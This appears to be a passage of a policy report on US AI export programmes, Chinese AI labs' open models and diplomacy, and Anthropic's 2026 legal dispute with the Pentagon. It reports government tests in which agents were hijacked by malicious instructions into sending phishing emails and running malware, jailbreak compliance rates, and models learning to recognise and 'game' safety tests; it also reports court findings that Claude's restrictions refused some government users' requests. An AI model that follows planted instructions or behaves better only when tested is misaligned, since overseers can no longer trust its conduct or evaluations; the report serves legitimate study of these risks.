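The US government has tried to reduce the risk by having American companies operate most of the hardware. On 23 November 2026 it agreed to allow exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). The deal includes rules on physical and remote access and on checking customers' identities, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau will monitor compliance.

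IFP explains that Washington might prefer data centres with American operators because the operator can check who its customers are, keep records of roughly how they use the computers, and revoke their access. A government that sells the chips outright gives up most of that control. For the buyer, having an American operator means that a foreign company can lock it out of computers in its own country.

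### Executive Order 14320

Trump signed Executive Order 14320, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), on 23 July 2025. Its stated foreign-policy purpose is to get American AI technologies, standards and "governance models" adopted worldwide, in order to strengthen US alliances and secure US technological dominance. It also aims to make other countries less dependent on AI from American adversaries.

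The order put the Commerce Department in charge of choosing packages of American AI for export. Commerce must first consult the State, Defense (since renamed War) and Energy departments and the White House science office. The military therefore has a say in which commercial AI products the government promotes, although Commerce makes the final choice.

Once Commerce has chosen the packages, the State Department has the largest role. It leads the strategy for promoting them and chairs the group of agencies that coordinates federal loans, loan guarantees, investments and insurance. It must also study foreign regulations that hold back American products and help partner countries create "pro-innovation" rules. Lehane had made a similar proposal in March, asking that American diplomats encourage "pro-growth safety and security policies" abroad. If a country wanted to require its own safety tests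 before a model's release, the State Department could treat the requirement as a trade barrier.

### The April 2026 call for proposals

Commerce opened the programme to applications on 1 April 2026, months later than the order had required. The rules appear in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A consortium is a team of companies, led by an American one, that together can supply a "full-stack" package with five layers:

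- hardware and related infrastructure, such as chips, servers and cloud services
- systems for collecting and labelling data
- AI models
- security for the models and systems
- applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming

The team doesn't need a buyer to apply. It applies to have its package added to a list that American officials will show to foreign governments and companies, which can buy some layers without the rest.

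The rules on American content and ownership differ by layer. Commerce presumes that hardware qualifies as American if at least 51 per cent of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States. A chip that an American company designs but a Taiwanese factory makes may therefore count for much less than its full price. The AI model's owner must be at least 51 per cent American-owned and free of control by a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. No company from such a country may join the consortium or work for it as a subcontractor or local partner. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the exclusion of Chinese technology as "near total". The small exception is hardware, where the notice requires applicants to disclose products from Chinese providers.

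Even if a package meets these rules, the Secretary of Commerce must still find that it serves the national interest. He considers its compliance with the rules, its contribution to the goals of the executive order, its national-security risks and its cybersecurity. There is no scoring formula and no limit on the number of packages. A package generally has a stronger case in a market where American officials could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology.

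Companies offering designated packages can receive introductions to foreign officials, promotion at government events, faster review of export licences and referrals for federal financing. None of this is guaranteed, and the government may still refuse a licence or a loan, or support a rival package.

### The same hardware with three different models

A hypothetical package for Brazil includes $100 million of hardware, of which $55 million is American content, and its data, security and application layers also meet the rules. At 55 per cent, it passes the 51 per cent threshold. With only $45 million of American content, the package would lose the presumption in its favour, but Commerce could still approve it as an exception.

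In the simplest case, the model comes from a company that is mostly American-owned, and the package qualifies for the national-interest decision. The Secretary could still reject it, for example after deciding that the consortium had not adequately addressed the risk that its chips would be diverted to China.

The package fails the ownership rule if it includes a French company's closed model. Commerce can make an exception for a foreign "National Champion Enterprise", but only in a package for that company's home country, so the French model could qualify for sale alongside American hardware in France but not in Brazil. If the French model is open-weight, however, an American company could deploy, adapt, secure and support it for the Brazilian buyer, and the package would satisfy the rule.

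The International Trade Administration will not designate a package that contains an open-weight model from a Chinese company, even if an American company does all the work of adapting and running the model. Whether a French model qualifies depends on who controls it in use, but a Chinese model is excluded because of who made it. Security could justify the difference, since a developer might hide harmful behaviour that later users of the model fail to find. But the ban also serves the order's commercial aim of selling American models in place of Chinese ones.

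### No required test for dangerous capabilities

The notice doesn't require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities. The closest it comes is listing "other risk-mitigation considerations" among the national-security factors. Officials could use this phrase to ask for test results, but applicants don't have to supply any.

The security layer refers to standards from NIST, the American standards agency, that help an organisation protect its computers and data from intruders. They do not cover what a system would do for a legitimate customer, which is what tests for dangerous capabilities examine, so a consortium could meet them perfectly and still sell a model that explained how to culture a pathogen. IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* quotes a passage from the AI Action Plan that had likewise called for deals to meet American "security requirements and standards".

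An American model that no outsider has tested can therefore be eligible, while a Chinese open-weight model is excluded however well it performs in safety tests. The large American labs do test their models under their own frameworks, and OpenAI has promised to do so before each deployment. But eligibility doesn't depend on those promises, so a model would remain eligible if its lab weakened its framework.

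The programme's website, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*, describes the packages as "vetted", which could easily mislead foreign buyers. A health ministry in Nairobi, for example, might think the US government had checked the models for danger, but the published criteria concern ownership, cybersecurity and the American national interest.

As a partial remedy, IFP had proposed that the government work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to offer packages with tools that let buyers evaluate American models themselves. The tools would mainly check performance and compliance with local law, so they would not replace specialist tests for weapons-related abilities. But a buyer could verify some of a seller's claims without relying on the seller or on Washington. The call for proposals did not include the idea.

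### Seventy-eight applications and thirty-three packages

Companies had submitted 78 applications by the deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that Commerce announced the first 33 designated consortia on 16 November. That was about two months later than the notice's timetable implied, even for applications that arrived on the last day. The other 45 applicants may still be selected, because Commerce called these the first packages and unsuccessful teams may apply again.

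By then the programme had a new name, the American SI Exports Program. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", which the administration now uses in place of "AI". The International Trade Administration's web page *National SI Center* (2026) gives the new name of the centre that receives the applications, which was still the National AI Center in April. In AI research, "superintelligence" normally means a system far more capable than any human, but the programme uses the term for ordinary business software as well.

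Salesforce, an American business-software company, leads one of the 33 consortia. The package runs on Salesforce's cloud system and combines the company's own AI models with models from other companies. A frontier lab could supply models to a package like this without joining the consortium, because only the largest supplier of each layer has to join.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions are less certain. The day before the announcement, The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration planned to name both labs, along with Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and others, as AI "national champions" to help them compete with Chinese rivals abroad. Stan (2026) relays the report, which relied on people familiar with the plans, in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'*. Three days after the designations, Stan still described the labs as "reportedly set to be named". The report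 is good evidence of the administration's intentions, but it doesn't establish that either lab is in one of the 33 packages or what it would supply. It also uses "national champion" for American companies, whereas the April notice uses a similar title only for foreign ones.

If Anthropic joins, its relationship with the government will be unusual, because the government both cut off the company's foreign users and offered to help it find new ones in the same year.

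### Pax Silica and the new chip licences

The export programme helps American companies sell finished AI systems. Pax Silica, a partnership led by the State Department, is meant to secure the supplies needed to build them, from minerals to chips. The America First Policy Institute is a think tank close to the Trump administration. Its paper *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* treats the two as a pair and credits both with promoting and protecting American AI exports.

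The partnership grew during 2026. In June, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reported new American initiatives to expand it. In December, *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reported that the United States and nine partners had since signed a San Francisco Declaration on securing AI supply chains. The plans include a $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, which are small sums for an industry in which a single data centre can cost billions. The December report questions how the partners will finance and monitor the plans.

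Washington can also restrict the supply of chips to countries it hopes to win over. Three days after it announced the 33 packages, the Commerce Department introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because it saw a higher risk that chips sent there would be diverted. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted chips for American-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements, so these companies can put advanced chips in a Brazilian data centre without the licence that a Brazilian company would need. The requirement also makes the export programme's faster licensing more valuable, because more sales now need a licence.

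The new rule may well reduce smuggling, but it also gives governments such as Brazil's and Indonesia's another reason to see long-term partnerships as coercive. IFP, which wants the export programme to attract both countries, warned that such governments might see the partnerships this way.

### Would the deals have happened anyway?

Supporters see the programme as a way to gain lasting influence. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *America has a plan to win the AI export race* argues that a government that builds its services on one country's technology finds it increasingly expensive to switch, and that the rules built into the first system tend to outlast the first contract. The America First Policy Institute adds that American standards will spread with American products. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), Commerce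 Secretary Howard Lutnick said the programme would deepen ties with allies.

This is statecraft by Norris's definition, because the government is deliberately steering companies for a strategic purpose. It also avoids the main difficulty Norris identified, since the companies already want to sell abroad. But a government that pays companies to do what they already want to do may get nothing extra for its money. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, advised the government to spend only on exports the market would not deliver, and to concentrate on "swing markets" that companies might neglect.

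Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) argues that the call for proposals ignored this problem. The government named no priority countries and explained its four criteria for the national interest in fewer than 70 words. It left companies to choose the markets and explain why their choice served the United States. The first project marketed under the programme was a data centre in South Korea, a close ally whose technology companies already buy from American suppliers. The article proposes that Commerce instead ask each applicant what is blocking a particular deal and how federal help would fix it.

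The same criticism applies to the Salesforce package. The company says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so it has little need for an introduction to foreign governments in general. It may still need one in a country where a Chinese supplier is ahead, but the designation alone doesn't show where Salesforce will use its new status.

The government also lacks the money to redirect the industry. By IFP's count, the two agencies most likely to finance the programme can commit about $305 billion over six years across all the projects they support. The largest American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. IFP still thinks modest help can matter in the right place. For example, a federal guarantee can make a loan affordable for a foreign buyer, and a bank with political-risk insurance may lend in a country it would otherwise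 avoid.

Supporting only the deals that need help has a drawback, as Just Security concedes. A project that no company would build without government support may have no customers once built. IFP warns against building more than a country can use, citing a one-gigawatt data centre in Kenya, planned by Microsoft and G42, that has reportedly stalled. Governments in the contested markets are also the ones that most want to avoid relying on either Washington or Beijing.

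US government backing may even put buyers off. France chose Microsoft's cloud for its national health-data platform, then moved it to a French supplier after years of controversy over possible American access to the data. The controversy arose even though the US government had not endorsed the project. When Washington promotes a lab's products, critics abroad have an easier argument against the lab, and its claim to serve all of humanity becomes harder to believe.

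A second track, for "on-demand" consortia, opened on 30 November 2026. Companies can now apply for help with a single deal and supply only the layers the buyer wants, which answers the complaint that Washington was assembling packages nobody had asked for. A named buyer should also make it easier to judge whether a deal needed federal help, though Commerce would have to ask what the buyer would do without that help.

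## Chinese AI labs and Chinese diplomacy, 2023–2026

China has also made offers to many of the countries that the United States hopes to supply with AI. Since 2023 the Chinese government has promised developing countries a larger say in governing AI and help in building it, while Chinese companies have let anyone download some of their best models for free. The government did not direct all of this, and by mid-2026 its officials were discussing whether to hold back the most advanced models.

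### What China has offered and delivered

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a forum in Beijing for partners in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. In it, China declared that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and called for testing based on a system's level of risk. It also opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology, obviously referring to US limits on chip exports to China, which Washington had tightened the day before.

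In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, which more than 140 countries co-sponsored. That September China promised developing countries ten training programmes by the end of 2025, and held a first workshop in Shanghai the same month. Premier Li Qiang presented a broader Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its own AI Action Plan. The Chinese plan covers computing infrastructure, open-source communities and the sharing of information about safety threats.

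Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia. Indonesia is also one of the five countries covered by Washington's new chip licences in November. The organisation is independent of the UN, although the UN Secretary-General attended the signing. Its stated aims, such as ensuring that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", are too general to show what members will have to do.

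The UN resolution and the new organisation are real diplomatic results. The value of the training is harder to judge because holding a workshop doesn't show that the participants' countries can build or run anything they couldn't before.

China has also talked to Washington about AI. During Xi's visit to the United States in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to meet again in November. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called the talks "the first AI Dialogue", though officials from the two countries had already discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) reports that Xie appealed for cooperation on AI.

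### Why downloadable models suit the offer

China's companies have probably done more for this offer than its diplomats have. Suppose a university in Jakarta downloads one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models and adapts it to Indonesian. If Beijing then ordered Alibaba to stop serving Indonesia, the university's copy would keep working. Alibaba could withhold later versions or attach stricter terms to them, and it could close the university's cloud account as quickly as Anthropic switched off its models in June 2026.

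Chinese diplomats can therefore point to models that no later order can withdraw, while the leading American labs mostly sell access to models on servers they control. According to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, 39 per cent of the adapted models created on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the first half of 2025 were based on Alibaba's Qwen models.

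The same openness makes these models a poor instrument of coercion. Once a user has downloaded a copy, Beijing can't cut off access to it, which Farrell and Newman would call a chokepoint, or see the user's requests. China may still gain influence gradually, as engineers get used to its models and companies come to rely on future versions.

### Commercial choice and state direction

Chinese companies began releasing open models before Beijing made it national policy. Alibaba published its first open Qwen models in August 2023, and DeepSeek, a lab that grew out of a hedge fund, released its R1 model in January 2025. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, called for open-source projects with international influence.

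The companies had commercial reasons to release their models for free. American export controls left them short of chips to serve foreign customers themselves, and many of those customers would not have sent their data to servers in China anyway. Alibaba can also earn money when people run its free models on its cloud.

There is better evidence that the Chinese state supports AI labs than that it gives them orders. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report with the House Select Committee on China, states that leading Chinese developers make heavy losses and rely on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. It also quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". People close to the government evidently saw the strategic value of open release, but this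 doesn't establish that anyone told DeepSeek or the Beijing start-up Moonshot to publish a particular model.

### Limits on models, money and travel

The state's influence over the labs is easier to see in its restrictions. In the month before 8 July 2026, the commerce ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Three people familiar with the talks described them to Reuters, whose report ran in The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The limits under discussion covered both open and closed models, though two of the sources said they might apply only to future models. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system that would bar developers from publicly releasing the most sensitive models.

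Chinese labs were still releasing leading models for download in December, but officials had already begun restricting cross-border investment. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up founded in China, and in June the government tightened its control over overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data. It published further rules for Chinese companies expanding abroad on 1 July, according to TechNews' *中國加強監管海外投資，限制 AI 高科技人才外流* (2026).

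Some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, have needed official permission to travel abroad since early 2026. By September the requirement extended to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Taiwanese site Newtalk (2026). It's unclear whether the family requirement covers every restricted employee. Rules in force since 15 September also let officials stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control law in a way that could endanger China's industrial or technological security.

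Norris expected a divided state to have trouble controlling its companies. The Chinese government is divided over AI, with its diplomats promoting open access while its commerce ministry considers closing it off. But the travel rules give lab leaders a personal reason to agree to informal government requests.

### Safety promises and content rules

Chinese labs have published less about dangerous capabilities than the leading American labs. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu, and in December 2024 DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a domestic set, promising among other things to have testers attack their models in search of weaknesses. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with risk thresholds much like those of the American labs.

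Outsiders may learn little from such promises. Z.ai, for example, released its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026 without reporting benchmark results for cyberattack skills, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Z.ai may have tested these things without publishing the results, which the Seoul text allows.

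Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public on the mainland to make it uphold "core socialist values", and services that could sway public opinion need a security assessment. The rules don't apply to services offered only abroad, but when a company trains one model for both markets, foreign users also get the effects of that training. Those who download the model avoid any filter on the company's website, but the refusals it learned in training remain until someone retrains it to remove them.

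DeepSeek's R1 refuses about 85 per cent of politically sensitive prompts, according to *Chinese AI Models Face Global Trust Deficit Due to Censorship* (2026), an Indian news agency report. Such a figure depends heavily on which prompts the testers choose.

### The US government's tests of DeepSeek

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In one security test, it ran the models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and tried to divert them with malicious instructions. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, was on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow those instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords in the simulation.

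CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

CAISI measured political bias by asking the models 190 open-ended questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

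A ratio doesn't show how common the problem is, but a later test gives some idea. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Someone using the model in Chinese in Singapore would therefore see far more of this bias than someone using it in Spanish in Mexico.

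CAISI has an interest in the outcome of its evaluations. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the programme for exporting American AI, and the White House ordered it to evaluate Chinese models in the AI Action Plan. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the DeepSeek results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The bias test also covered only misleading claims from Beijing, so it could not show whether a model favoured misleading claims from Washington.

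CAISI's later findings were more favourable to Chinese models, which makes its work more credible. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's best model cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in May 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also found that publicly known attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2 and that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests. However, GLM-5.2 never refused to develop software exploits when the task was not framed as openly malicious, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

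The GLM-5.2 comparison favoured the American models in one respect. CAISI tested them with the extra filters their developers provide, but ran a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers. This setup reflects what someone who downloads the Chinese model would get, and that person could also remove its trained refusals. It doesn't measure how well Z.ai protects its hosted service.

### What other studies found

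Research outside the US government also suggests that DeepSeek's answers vary with the language of the question. The Policy Genome project put seven questions about the war in Ukraine to six models from different countries. According to CEPA, an American think tank, DeepSeek's English and Ukrainian answers were largely accurate, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points or added misleading details. Seven questions are too few to estimate reliably how often this happens. CEPA also describes an Estonian report in which DeepSeek's answer to a question about the atrocities in Bucha included an unprompted claim that China had "consistently supported peace and dialogue".

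American models share some apparent biases with Chinese ones. Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan, in *Hawkish AI?*, gave DeepSeek more than 400 international crisis scenarios. It chose more hawkish responses than OpenAI's GPT-4o did, but its choices resembled those of Google's Gemini and a small Llama model from Meta. If the researchers had compared DeepSeek only with GPT-4o, they might have blamed Chinese training for its hawkishness.

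Tests of Chinese models may also become less reliable as the models learn to recognise them, because a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models' ability to recognise tests rose within a few months from almost nothing to near the level of American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a test scenario was probably fictional.

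### How far behind Chinese models are

CAISI estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It used item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which tasks the models solve. A model has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and a higher chance when its ability is greater. On CAISI's published scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 had an even chance of solving.

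CAISI contrasted its estimate with DeepSeek's own benchmark results, which CAISI said put V4 only about two months behind. But DeepSeek had conceded a gap of roughly three to six months in its technical paper, as CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* points out. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick them for their results. But outsiders can't repeat its private tests, and two of the three benchmarks on which V4 trailed GPT-5.5 most were private.

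By December the overall gap appeared smaller. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, while the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Raschka and CAISI used different methods, so the change from eight months to three is not a precise measure of progress. His comparison leaves out the stronger models that American labs have not released.

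Chinese models have been further behind in cyberattack skills. In July, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench in tests by the American and British governments. The benchmark measures how far a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks. The top American models averaged 76 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months for open-weight models.

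### The House chairs' report

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published the results of an inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The inquiry also covered whether American policy left companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

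*US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (Prokerala, 2026) gives the companies' own figures for their use of Chinese models. Airbnb uses adapted Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a Moonshot model, but this became public only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model.

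The chairmen compare this trend with the spread of Huawei equipment. Congress later paid $5 billion to remove equipment made by Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE. The companies' evidence only partly supports the comparison. DoorDash estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model would take six months, but it could drop most of the others almost immediately. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing. The committees also accept that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. The Cursor case better supports their proposal for an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, because customers can't assess a model they don't know they are using.

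The House Homeland Security Committee makes a stronger case about cyberattacks. It cites an unnamed American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. It also cites break-ins at South Korean banks, where the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. These risks are serious, but they arise because anyone can download a capable model, so stopping Airbnb from using Qwen would not have prevented the break-ins.

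The chairmen recommended 12 measures, including an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that none of the three companies immediately responded to a request for comment. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies would always put lower initial costs ahead of security.

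The Chinese government had already answered one of the report's main accusations, that Chinese labs copied American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. When American agencies accused six Chinese companies of this in September, the foreign ministry dismissed the claims as unfounded smears (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). In July, China's commerce ministry had accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026).

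Before the House report appeared, Remler (2026) argued in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that the United States should neither ban Chinese models nor ignore their risks. The companies' evidence fits that view. A customer-service model on Airbnb's own servers poses a different risk from an agent with access to a power company's control systems, even if both run on Qwen.

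## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, 2026

American officials distrust Chinese models because of the government behind them. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled an American lab, Anthropic, a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for every lawful purpose. The public record is unusually detailed because Anthropic sued and the government had to file emails and memos in court.

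### The contract and the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) contains many of the undisputed facts about the next two years. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

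Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were looser than its public ones. By January 2026 they allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, collect some intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. When Anthropic announced exceptions for governments in 2024, it kept its ban on malicious cyber operations. The company may not regard military cyberattacks as malicious, but nobody reading its public policy could have known that it allowed them.

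The two remaining bans prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a human decision. Both bans existed only in the terms of use. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, so it had to trust the military to obey them.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar language into every contract for AI services.

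Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. The Army had told ITT much the same in 1945. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

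A Pentagon spokesman, quoted by DW, said the military had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic had banned: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons without human involvement. But the two sides could not agree on the wording. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the latest draft contained "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". Amodei (2026) refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*.

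### From social media posts to a formal ban

In a Truth Social post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with it. Neither post cited any legal authority, Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) told their law firm's clients in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*. Several agencies nevertheless began cutting off Claude the same day.

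Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. The notice relied on two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

Congress passed the first law, Section 3252, in 2010 to protect sensitive military systems, such as those for intelligence work or commanding troops. It lets the Secretary exclude a supplier because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system or secretly add unwanted functions to it. He must first decide in writing that nothing less intrusive would work, and explain to Congress what else he considered. The second law, Section 4713, is part of a 2018 act on the security of federal supply chains. The Pentagon used it to bar both its own staff and contractors from putting Claude in its information systems.

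Suppose a contractor uses Claude in software it is building for the Pentagon and also in its own payroll department. The formal designation requires the contractor to remove Claude from the Pentagon software but lets it keep Claude in payroll. Under Hegseth's post, it would have had to drop Claude completely or lose its military business. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised that part of the post. A foreign customer with no Pentagon work could keep using Claude in either case.

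The "supply-chain risk" label normally goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. Pentagon instructions from 2012 described the risk as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the Section 3252 designation of Anthropic unprecedented.

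### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the Section 3252 designation and the orders in the two posts. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military supplies during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Contractors therefore still had duties under Section 4713, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* warned.

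The government first argued that Anthropic could sabotage Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memo that justified the label. He argued that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied that the military runs a fixed copy, which the company can't access, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government offered no evidence against this and shifted to the risk that Anthropic might hide something in a future version.

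Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and misused Section 3252. She noted that a supplier could in principle hide a flaw in any AI model, so this risk was not specific to Anthropic. She also doubted that the Pentagon believed its own warning, because Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say that a deal was "very close". The government planned to appeal (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*).

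On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Lin had given little weight to what appear to be some of the same incidents. The refusals she examined came from the ordinary commercial model, used by a public health agency, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the military operation, but Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

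The courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Lin thought it was punishing Anthropic for speaking out, whereas the appeals court thought it was responding to the company's refusal to accept an essential contract term. There is evidence for both. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract term, so a quiet refusal might have brought the label too. But the contract dispute doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from buying anything from Anthropic, or why Michael complained in a memo about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

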